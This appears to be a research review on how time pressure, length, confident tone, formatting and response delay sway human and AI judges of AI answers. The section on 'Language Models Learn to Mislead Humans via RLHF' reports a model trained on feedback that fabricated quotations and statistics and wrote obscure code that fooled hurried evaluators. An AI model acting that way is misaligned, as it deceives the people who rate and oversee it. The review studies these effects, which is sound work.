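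*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* reports a later experiment, which made sure that students were involved by letting them vote on their own exam questions. It found no significant main effect of either involvement or the number of arguments. The arguments were of moderate quality, so gains and losses may have cancelled out among involved students, but this doesn't explain why uninvolved students didn't respond to nine arguments. Nine arguments also contain more information than three, so their number is a less pure surface cue than length was in Wood's experiment.

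None of these studies varied reading time. They are evidence that length can sway readers who know or care little, but a hurried reader may know and care a lot.

### Limiting the time to read or grade

In *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences* (1983), Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund varied time pressure in three experiments with 200 high-school students and 144 female trainee teachers in Israel. They studied the effects of first impressions, ethnic stereotypes in grading essays, and anchoring, which is the pull of an initial number on a later estimate. All three effects were stronger under time pressure. Kruglanski and Freund argued that people under time pressure "freeze" on an early judgment and become less aware of alternatives and of evidence against it.

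The essay experiment resembles the worked example. A teacher can infer a pupil's ethnic origin from the name in a second, while judging the essay takes minutes. The quality of the essay matters more, so a teacher who simplified by focusing on the most important attribute would rely on it even more when hurried. Greater reliance on ethnic origin fits a rule that favors the attributes that are quickest to read.

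The result for first impressions is more ambiguous, because a hurried reader who starts at the top and skims the rest will give the beginning more weight without having changed the rule for combining what they read. Either way, a strong opening would count for more with hurried raters.

Kruglanski and Freund also expected people who feared that others would evaluate their judgment to freeze less on early impressions, and expected time pressure to affect them more. The reasoning seems to be that people with nothing to fear from a mistake settle on an early impression anyway, so a deadline changes little. If this applies to rating, a time limit would do the most damage among raters whose work someone checks, and an employer who compared hurried and unhurried raters without checking either group's work might find no difference because both were careless.

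A follow-up, *The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, confirmed the results for first impressions in three more experiments, one of which varied time pressure. It also varied the fear of being wrong in a new way, by changing the consequences a mistake would have for the person being judged. Both sets of experiments come from the same research programme and share a theory, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated experiments would.

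*Comprehension's Role in Persuasion* (Ratneshwar and Chaiken, 1991) reports two consumer research studies in which people judged a new product whose inventor was either an expert or a novice. The first varied how long people could see the information, and the second varied background knowledge that helped them make sense of the description. When people understood little of the description, they based their opinion of the product on the inventor's expertise.

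The second study produced poor understanding without a time limit, which suggests that hurry matters because it keeps people from understanding what they read. If so, a short time limit would do little to a rater who knows the subject well enough to understand an answer quickly. A rater with plenty of time may still go by surface cues if the answer is about an unfamiliar branch of law. The credentials came before the product description and were about as long, which makes it harder to explain the result by the length of the cue alone, though Kruglanski and Thompson still judged the credentials easier to process.

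A fast speaker also limits the time people have to think. In *Speed of Speech and Persuasion*, fast speech reduced the effect of argument strength on agreement in both groups of listeners. It made the message more persuasive only among moderately involved listeners, because they found the speaker more credible. Speed served as a surface cue for this group, but written text has no equivalent cue.

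### Confidence and the cost of checking

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked students to compare two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various shares would rise. One advisor's probabilities roughly matched how often he was right, while the other's were more extreme. Both were right equally often about whether a share would rise. Two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident advisor, according to an announcement by Wake Forest University, and most thought that he knew more. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic. They did not vary how much time the students had.

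*Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) came closer to the worked example by varying the cost of checking. In its second study, 377 people guessed strangers' weight from five photographs, received an estimate from an advisor, and could then revise their guess. The advisor was always right or always wrong, and expressed either high confidence (about 95% on average) or low confidence (about 30%). After each photograph, one group learned for free how accurate the advisor had been, another never learned it, and a third could give up one lottery ticket to find out. People could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

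The table shows how far people moved from their first guess towards the advisor's estimate, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 all the way.

| | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor | Accurate advisor | Inaccurate advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free feedback | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| No feedback | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

When feedback was free, advisors' accuracy had a clear effect on how far people moved towards their advice, but advisors' confidence did not. The reverse was true without feedback. People who had to pay for feedback bought it only about a fifth of the time, and they resembled the group without feedback. They moved 0.77 of the way towards confident advisors and 0.54 of the way towards unconfident ones, and accuracy had no significant effect.

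They also bought it less often from confident advisors, an average of 0.63 times out of five, compared with 1.58 for unconfident ones. In the worked example, the easy cue replaces checking only when there is no time to check, but here it also discouraged checking. A rater who reads a confident answer might likewise decide not to check it, even with time to spare, and so miss an error that checking would have exposed.

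Giving up a lottery ticket is different from facing a time limit, though, and people could check only the advisor's record. They got the feedback after their final guess, so it could help only with later photographs. A rater who checks a fact learns about the answer at hand, which is more useful and should make checking more attractive. People may also have been right not to pay half of their maximum earnings for such information.

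Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people who tend to reflect regard moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is very certain. If hurry suppresses reflection, these people might start to prefer the most confident advisor. But the study compared different kinds of people, and the difference between them may not predict how hurry affects the same person.

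Like length, confidence is a sensible cue when people have no reason to fake it. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) paid pairs of people to identify a target together, but gave only one partner strong information about it. In their first experiment, which used faces, the better-informed partner tended to be more confident and therefore more persuasive. The partners had the same interests, unlike a salesperson and a customer.

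### True and false news

If hurried readers fall back on easy cues, those cues should influence beliefs more under time pressure. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022), in *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, tested this with news headlines. They showed 16 true and 16 false headlines, formatted as Facebook posts, to 760 Americans and paid them for correct judgments. About half had six seconds per headline, and the others had no limit. Accuracy was 69.6% with the limit and 72.7% without it.

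The researchers separately estimated discrimination, *d*, which is how well people tell true headlines from false ones, and response bias, *b*, which is their general tendency to say "true". In their statistical model, a typical person calls a true headline true with probability Φ(*b* + *d*/2) and a false one true with probability Φ(*b* − *d*/2). Time pressure lowered *d* from 1.44 to 1.17 but barely changed *b* (from −0.39 to −0.34), so hurried people more often called true headlines false and false headlines true.

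Familiarity was the strongest easy cue. People who said they had seen a headline before were much more likely to call it true. The table gives the probability of a "true" answer, calculated from the published estimates.

| | No time limit | Six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, unfamiliar | 63% | 60% |
| False headline, unfamiliar | 13% | 18% |
| True headline, familiar | 95% | 93% |
| False headline, familiar | 72% | 70% |

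For false headlines, familiarity, the easy cue, raised the probability of believing them by 59 percentage points without a time limit and by 52 points with one. Time pressure reduced discrimination between true and false headlines by 18% and the effect of familiarity by 11%. These reductions are roughly equal, as they would be if time pressure added noise to people's judgments. People were also more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics. Time pressure did not noticeably change this, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate change.

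This is good evidence against the idea that any time pressure makes people rely on easy cues. But the time limit was mild, since people in a pilot study took a median of 6.9 seconds without one. The unhurried readers also couldn't do much with their extra time, because a headline takes a few seconds to read and has no attribute that is slow to check but settles whether it is true. Familiarity was self-reported after each judgment, so some people may have claimed to remember a headline because they had just called it true.

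In an earlier study by Bago, Rand and Pennycook, which Sultan and colleagues describe, people had seven seconds to judge each headline while also performing a second task. They could then reconsider without any pressure, and their revised judgments were more accurate, mainly because they believed fewer false headlines. Hurry and distraction together had made people more likely to believe false headlines, whereas the time limit alone in the later experiment impaired judgments of both true and false headlines.

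Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021), in *Judging fast and slow*, tested a related cue, repetition, under much tighter limits. People tend to believe statements they have encountered before, and the researchers expected time pressure to strengthen this tendency. They ran three experiments with 70, 149 and 98 people, who had 650 milliseconds, one second, or an individual limit averaging about 0.8 seconds to answer "true" or "false". Repetition raised the share of "true" answers from 51% to 61% in the first experiment and from 52% to 57% in the second. Time pressure did not make the effect larger in any of the three experiments.

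The same article cites an experiment by Hilbig and colleagues that found the opposite for recognition. People who had two seconds to judge which of two objects ranked higher on some measure, such as which of two cities was larger, relied more on whether they recognised the name and less on other knowledge. Recognition is quick, but it is also a good cue to city size, so the result is consistent with people using the most important cues first as well as with their using the easiest to read first.

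The time limits in *Judging fast and slow* were short, but the clock started only after people had read or heard the whole statement. In the second experiment, hurried people also distinguished true statements from false ones about as well as unhurried people did. One second was evidently enough for them to recall what they knew, so they didn't need a simpler cue. A rater who has to read two long answers spends most of the time reading, and a time limit cuts into the reading first.

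## Experiments that change the length, formatting or tone of AI answers

Researchers have studied how the length, formatting and tone of AI answers affect which ones people prefer, in some cases by rewriting the same answer in different styles. The results show how much these surface cues sway raters who have no deadline. They do not show an effect of time pressure, because the researchers did not vary how long people had to judge.

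### Confident tone and missed errors

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports the most detailed experiment on tone. The researchers had five language models answer how-to questions, summarise news articles and describe products. For some answers, they gave the model one of four hidden instructions: respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", respond in a cautious, uncertain way, use complex language, or use short, simple words. For others, they gave no extra instruction.

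Separate groups of crowdworkers gave the 1,500 answers an overall score from 1 to 5, marked seven types of error, and rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers also checked 300 answers carefully themselves, in case the instructions had changed how many errors the models made. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error and the share that misrepresented something in the user's request, excluding answers in which the model refused to help.

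| Instruction to the model | Factual error, crowd | Factual error, researchers | Misrepresents request, crowd | Misrepresents request, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors, and missed more when the tone was assertive. They marked factual errors in 7.1% of the cautious answers and 2.2% of the assertive ones, although the researchers found errors about twice as often in the assertive ones. The crowdworkers' rate was 57% of the researchers' for cautious answers, 21% for answers without an instruction, and 9% for assertive ones. Complex language made no clear difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

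The researchers' percentages are based on few answers. They are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the assertive answers may not really have contained more errors. The main result doesn't depend on that difference, because if both kinds of answer had contained the same number of errors, the crowd should have marked the same number in each, but they marked less than a third as many in the assertive ones.

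The crowd's figures also understate how well individual crowdworkers did, because the researchers combined four people's marks by majority, counting a tie as half. If each person notices an error 30% of the time, the combined figure is only about 22%.

The crowdworkers had no deadline, but they had a reason to hurry because they earned 60 pence for checking two answers for all the types of error. They had instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. Raters who earn a fixed sum per comparison face much the same opportunity-cost time pressure. The crowdworkers might have trusted confident answers less if the researchers had paid them by the hour.

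Answers that people rated as more assertive also got higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), and so did more complex ones (0.53). Hosking and colleagues note that the influence could run either way, since good answers may come across as more assertive. The instructions also changed more than tone, because the one that asked for caution raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

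An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 900 answers, helps explain why factual errors lower an answer's score so little. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. Crowdworkers also let their general impression influence how they judged details. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different question, they rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, though neither fault depends on the question. When people looked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores reflected those errors more closely. Asking raters to check for errors before scoring might therefore help, though it would take more time per answer.

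### Longer answers and padded answers

Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way To Go*, found that people preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of 19,600 comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, found that people who compared answers in ten Indian languages also preferred the longer one slightly more often. This preference grew until the difference in length reached about 100 words, then shrank, perhaps because some models wrote gibberish in long answers. The crowdworkers in the experiment on tone also preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive.

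These are correlations, and as Singhal and colleagues point out, raters may have good reason to prefer a longer answer that tells them more.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to vary only the length of an answer. They had a language model lengthen the answer, then shorten the result. They compared these two versions, rather than using the original, so that both had been rewritten by the model. Three people judged each of 100 pairs. Excluding ties, the majority preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs.

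So people mostly chose the longer answer when length varied naturally, but mostly rejected it when a machine had stretched the text, probably because naturally longer answers usually contain more information. Preferences for jargon reversed in the same way. In a sample of preference data used to train reward models, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the comparisons in which only one answer had any. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to add jargon, people preferred the rewritten version 20.9% of the time. Writers who know a subject tend to use its terms, so jargon may normally come with better content.

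The difference could have other causes. Participants had to justify each choice in writing, which probably made them less likely to go by length. The rewriting also changed more than length in a published example, where a short sentence about the benefits of exercise became a long one with added details, such as 30 minutes of jogging a day, and much heavier wording. People may have disliked the wording more than the length.

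### How much the extra text contains

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from content in a formula:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers whether an answer is correct, consistent and inoffensive, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer given the question. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text a reader could not have predicted. Longer answers usually have more information mass, but repeated text adds none.

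The judge in these experiments was GPT-4, so the results concern an AI judge and not human raters. An answer pasted three times in a row won less than half of its comparisons with the original, so GPT-4 evidently didn't reward length alone. Requests for more detail produced answers that won more often, and requests for brevity produced answers that won less often.

The formula explains why length and preference go together, but it doesn't determine how much detail is too much. A reader who asks for the boiling point of water gains nothing from its history, however unpredictable that history is. Hu and colleagues count irrelevance as a loss of desirability, and answers full of unrelated details lost in their tests. But someone still has to make the difficult judgment of which details the reader wanted.

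### Lists, bold text and emojis

People like structure much more than padding. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers with more structure, such as numbered lists, people preferred the new version about nine times out of ten.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two AI models. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the preferred answers and 31.7% of the rejected ones, and bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%. Emojis were rare in both (0.7% and 0.6%). If lists occurred independently in the two answers, the answer with a list would have won about 58% of the comparisons in which only one had a list. The true share is higher because some questions lead both models to use lists, which leaves fewer such comparisons.

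But the preferred answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160, and a longer answer has more room for a list. Better models may also format their answers more. The votes therefore can't show how many of these wins were due to formatting, though researchers have tried to separate these effects statistically. The rewriting experiment is better evidence that people like structure for its own sake, although it used only 100 short questions.

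### Taste or mistake

Formatting can make an answer better. Someone who is cooking is right to prefer a recipe with numbered steps, because they are easier to follow than a paragraph. But someone who picks the numbered recipe because it looks more reliable, when its oven temperature is wrong, has made a mistake.

One way to tell a taste from a mistake is to ask whether the rater would make the same choice after learning what a careful check had found. If a rater knows that two answers contain the same facts and still wants the list, that is a taste a developer has no reason to correct. If the rater would have dropped the list on learning about the oven temperature, the list concealed a fault. By this test, the crowdworkers who overlooked factual errors in assertive answers were mistaken, because whether a statement is true doesn't depend on taste. A preference for longer answers could be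 either, depending on whether the reader wanted the extra text or only assumed that it contained something useful.

A confident tone is sometimes justified. People are right to give a lower rating to an answer that hedges about the boiling point of water. But Hosking and colleagues used an instruction to set how confident the model sounded, regardless of how likely its answer was to be correct.

Raters' tastes can also differ from users'. Bold headings help a rater who has to get through 50 comparisons in an afternoon, so the rater may prefer them. A user who asks one question and reads the whole answer might prefer plain paragraphs. The rater hasn't made an error, but a developer who trains a model on that preference is fitting it to people who skim.

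### What reward models learn from these preferences

A reward model can turn a weak tendency in people's choices into a consistent rule. Suppose it learns only that people choose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula from the opening section, it scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.557 / 0.443), or about 0.23. The difference is small, but the longer of two otherwise equal answers now gets the higher score every time, and training pushes the AI system towards higher-scoring answers.

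Singhal and colleagues observed much the same in practice. They trained a reward model on comparisons in which people had preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. Its scores for different answers to the same question had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. Training an AI system to score well on this model raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). Nearly all the gain in score came from this added length, and only 2% from higher scores for answers of a given length.

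Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers by length alone. A panel of simulated AI judges preferred the resulting system to the untrained one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the system trained with the full reward model. But when the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the untrained system, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, even though it was longer than the answers from the system trained on length. So training for length must have improved the answers in some other way too.

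Zhang and colleagues showed that a small amount of data can bias a reward model toward lists. They removed every example with a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. When two answers differed only in whether they had a list, the model scored the one with a list higher 51% of the time, which is close to chance. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the other was the same answer without one. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the model scored the answer with a list higher 71.5% of the time, and at 0.7% it did so 77.5% of the time. The full dataset had about 71,600 pairs before they removed any, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs.

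This was close to the worst case because the rest of the data contained no lists. Nothing contradicted the new examples, and only the list could explain why one answer had won. Ordinary preference data contains thousands of pairs in which the answer with a list loses, so a hundred careless votes for lists would have much less effect. A consistent bias towards lists across the whole dataset would still have an effect.

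The rewriting experiments allow a direct comparison between people and four reward models trained on the same preference data. The table shows how often people and each model preferred the version with more of the feature.

| Feature added by rewriting | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 34% | 60% |
| Jargon | 21% | 48% |
| Structure | about 90% | 90% |

Like people, the reward models rate structured answers higher, but they don't mark down padding and jargon as people do. One reason is that they were trained on ordinary comparisons, in which long and technical answers often did have more content. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore gave the models extra training pairs in which the losing answer had the unwanted feature. For length, this reduced the models' preference for the longer version by 15 percentage points, but their disagreement with people about which answer was better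 fell by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. For jargon, the disagreement fell by 17 points, which is unlikely to be chance.

AI judges can differ from human preferences more than reward models do. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split. When Zhang and colleagues tested pairs that differed in only one feature, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 86.75% of the time. Its preference for emojis is much stronger than anything in the human votes, so results from AI judges are a poor guide to what human raters would do.

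### Comparing two answers or scoring one at a time

Raters can compare two answers side by side or score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four AI judges to see which method made them easier to mislead. They noted which of two answers each judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. In side-by-side comparisons, the judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time. When they scored the answers separately from 1 to 7, the preference flipped 9% of the time.

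The coarse scale may explain part of this difference. Suppose a confident tone makes an answer seem 0.2 points better than an otherwise equal one. That answer would win every side-by-side comparison, but a judge who rounds to whole points would give both answers the same score about 80% of the time. Rounding would hide a real advantage of 0.2 points just as often. The judges behaved roughly this way on pairs of equal quality, giving identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but calling only 2% to 7% of the comparisons a tie, although ties were allowed.

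However, separate scoring could still detect differences in quality, at least when the faults were as clear as a missing keyword. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues' judges rated one answer that followed all the formatting instructions in the prompt and another that broke at least one but sounded assertive. The separate scores ranked the two correctly about as often as they did without the assertive tone, but the comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse answer had broken only one or two instructions.

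The evidence on human raters is less direct. Most of the people who worked on PARIKSHA told Watts and colleagues that comparing two answers was easier than scoring one, because they didn't have to examine every aspect of an answer. When scoring, they also had to search online for invented claims. This suggests that people check less when they compare, so surface cues would influence them more. But when scoring, raters had to say whether the answer contained invented claims, while when comparing, they only had to say which answer was better. They may have checked more when scoring because of that question, rather than because they saw one answer at a time.

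Tone can also affect raters who judge each answer separately. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment marked errors in each answer individually, and they still found fewer errors in the assertive ones. Comparing answers also has an advantage over scoring them separately, because when two answers contradict each other, the rater can see which claim to check.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring several qualities separately might reduce the influence of formatting. They cite UltraFeedback, a dataset that averages GPT-4's separate scores for honesty, helpfulness and two other qualities. In that dataset, the gap between preferred and rejected answers is small for bold text, but for lists it is 6.6 percentage points, close to the 7.2 points in the human votes from Chatbot Arena.

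### Answers that arrive slowly

The time an answer takes to appear can also serve as a surface cue. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people do three short writing or advice tasks with an AI assistant. The assistant began to answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and then wrote at the same speed for everyone. At the end, people rated its answers from 1 to 7.

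| Delay | Thoughtfulness |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 |

People also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 and 6.19). The delay had no significant effect on how clear or relevant the answers seemed, or on how much people trusted them. With seven ratings tested, one or two might differ by chance. The difference in thoughtfulness (p = 0.007) remains significant after a correction for this, but the difference in usefulness (p = 0.028) does not.

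Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the assistant was thinking or processing. Others suspected a bad connection, especially after long waits. The same model wrote all the answers, but people typed their own requests, so no two groups read identical texts. With about 80 people per group, large differences in answer quality between groups are unlikely.

Tan and colleagues let people read for as long as they liked and found that they felt little time pressure, however long the assistant took to answer. The delay could still affect ratings by giving a slower model an advantage over a faster one if raters watch both answers appear. A developer can prevent this by showing both answers at the same time, which is much easier than removing differences in length or tone.

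## Experiments that limit the time for judging AI output

Several researchers have timed people judging AI output. Some gave everyone the same time limit. Their experiments measure how well people judge under that limit, but researchers would have to vary the limit to find out how it affects people's judgment.

### Three minutes for a long passage

The best-known experiment with a single time limit tested whether training on human-style feedback makes an AI model's mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's output from before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method described in the opening section.

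In the first task, 35 freelancers, including teachers, writers and editors, judged answers to questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

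The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong overall, and how often they accepted a wrong output as correct. The second rate covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong judgments, before | Wrong judgments, after | False approvals, before | False approvals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
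| Questions, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but it made people accept many more of its mistakes. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

Three minutes was not enough to read the passage. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, 5,000 tokens take about 16 minutes, so an evaluator could read roughly a fifth of the text. Wen and colleagues report that evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for any other, so someone who ran out of time did better to guess than to say they were unsure.

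After training, the model supported its wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that evaluators found more convincing than its earlier inventions. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often. Someone who has read a fifth of the passage can notice a contradiction in the argument, but usually can't tell whether a quotation is genuine. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests. They wrote only a few, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

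The reward model for the question task was trained on judgments of similar arguments by people who had no time limit, and the programs only had to pass two simple tests, so neither training signal came from people with a three-minute limit. The experiment therefore shows how people with little time respond to a persuasive model, but not whether training with hurried raters makes a model more persuasive.

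### A model that could not learn to be right

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found that the question task gave the model little chance to learn anything except persuasion. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. It could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

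The model being trained received only the start of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as insufficient. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the training with the full stories, using the reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%. Because they had also switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step, they ran a check that kept those changes but took the restored text out again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the gain came from giving the models the stories.

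The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the missing text had been left out deliberately, because the human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other help in checking the arguments. Their criticism of the training seems right to me, since a developer who wanted correct answers would hardly hide the text from both models.

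People accepted more wrong answers from the trained model. The critique does not overturn this result, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the experiment. But the training was unusual enough that ordinary training on raters' preferences may mislead people much less.

### What the time limit did

Neither paper shows how much the three-minute limit mattered. Suppose evaluators with 20 minutes had accepted 20% of the model's wrong answers before its training and 25% afterwards. The increase would be 5 percentage points instead of 24, and the time limit would account for most of the harm. If they had accepted 20% before and 44% afterwards, extra time would have made them better judges overall, but training would still have raised their acceptance of wrong answers by 24 points. Wen and colleagues had no group with more time, so their data fit both possibilities.

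To show how time pressure affects people's judgments, an experiment has to vary the time limit, not just record how long people take. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked data that an AI system had suggested for a set of tables. They spent an average of 55 seconds whether or not they got the answer right. But after a statistical adjustment for differences between people, those who spent more time were more accurate. Both results can be true because careful people take longer, but everyone also takes longer on hard tables. Neither result shows what would happen if an employer cut the time.

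### Following advice to save time

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues at Harvard (2023) varied time pressure in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. They asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. People scored 1 for the best medicine, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 for a wrong one.

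In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw two clocks, one for the whole session and one that allowed 60 seconds per alien, though they could go over the 60 seconds. Some people saw the AI's recommendation with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving a first answer, some got a random mixture, and some had no AI help. "Followed bad advice" in the table is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people ended up agreeing with.

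| | Followed bad advice, no clocks | Followed bad advice, clocks | Seconds, no clocks | Seconds, clocks | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 41% | 59% | 76 | 41 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Advice after a first answer | 36% | 44% | 79 | 55 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Random mixture | 50% | 44% | 76 | 54 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| No advice | – | – | 86 | 44 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

When the advice came first, time pressure raised the share of bad advice that people followed by 18 percentage points. Random mistakes can't easily explain this. In the published example, people choose from five medicines, so someone who guesses agrees with the AI system only a fifth of the time, and more guessing would have lowered the share. Hurried people must have relied more on the recommendation, which they could read in a second or two.

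People did not necessarily follow the advice blindly. Half of the bad recommendations were for medicines that worked, which people could confirm quickly. A hurried person may have checked that the recommended medicine was acceptable and stopped there, which is satisficing. Relying on the advice also helped. Time pressure lowered scores by 0.15 points per puzzle for people without advice, but by only 0.03 for people who saw the advice first. Length or a confident tone would help a hurried rater in this way only if it indicated the better answer about as reliably as the advice did.

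The result is less consistent than it appears in the first row. People who got a random mixture of help followed bad advice slightly less often under time pressure. In an earlier experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a clock. When the advice came first, the rate rose only slightly with the clock, from 51% to 56%, which could be chance (p = 0.13).

Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people in the earlier experiment kept working fast after the clocks were removed. If raters do the same, an experimenter who compares each rater with and without a time limit will underestimate the limit's effect. Assigning different raters to different limits would be safer.

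The effect of a time limit also depends on which part of the task it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people first judged for themselves and then saw an AI recommendation. Giving people less time for the first judgment did not consistently make them rely more on the AI, but giving them less time to reconsider afterwards usually made them rely on it less, presumably because they stayed with their first answer.

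### A deadline on reviews nobody can judge well

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used texts instead of puzzles. They asked 302 people to decide whether hotel reviews of 45 to 120 words were genuine or fake. People gave a first answer, saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their minds. Each person judged reviews under three payment schemes:

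- a bonus of 50 cents for each correct answer
- the same bonus, with a loss of 80 cents for each incorrect answer
- the 50-cent bonus only for correct answers within 30 seconds

People took about 30 seconds per review when there was no time limit. With the 30-second limit they took about 20, although they could have used all 30 without losing any money. Their accuracy fell slightly. A time limit can evidently make people hurry more than it requires, at least when they are not used to it.

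The possible loss of 80 cents, by contrast, slowed people down. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but were hardly more accurate. Unaided people get only about 55% of these reviews right, so they had little to gain from looking longer. Raters have more to gain from extra time when they can check the claim they are judging.

Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried people relied more on the AI system, and one participant said that on the timed reviews they simply went with its decision. But the measurements don't fully fit this conclusion. If people follow advice more often regardless of its quality, they should correct more of their own mistakes when the advice is right and abandon more of their own correct answers when it is wrong. Under the time limit, people who saw explanations written by ChatGPT did abandon more correct answers, but they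 corrected a smaller share of their mistakes. This looks more like a failure to tell good advice from bad. Across all the groups, the statistical analysis showed no clear change in how often people corrected mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

In both experiments, the quick cue was a recommendation that named an answer. This is a much more direct cue than length or bold text, and participants had been told to expect help from it. A rater comparing two AI answers normally gets no recommendation and has to read both to judge which is better.

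### Ten minutes or thirty

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested a longer task. They asked 393 people to imagine they were city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. People read seven documents, some unreliable or irrelevant, and wrote an essay explaining their decision. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. In pilot tests without a limit, people had taken about 20 minutes.

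Some people could use a chatbot with access to the documents, either the whole time or only during the first or last third. The essay score mainly counts valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how trustworthy they are.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
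| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The effect of the chatbot on essay scores depended on the time available (p < 0.001). People with 10 minutes wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start, and early access was significantly better than late access but not significantly better than no access. People with 30 minutes seemed to do better if they started alone, but none of the differences between the four groups was significant.

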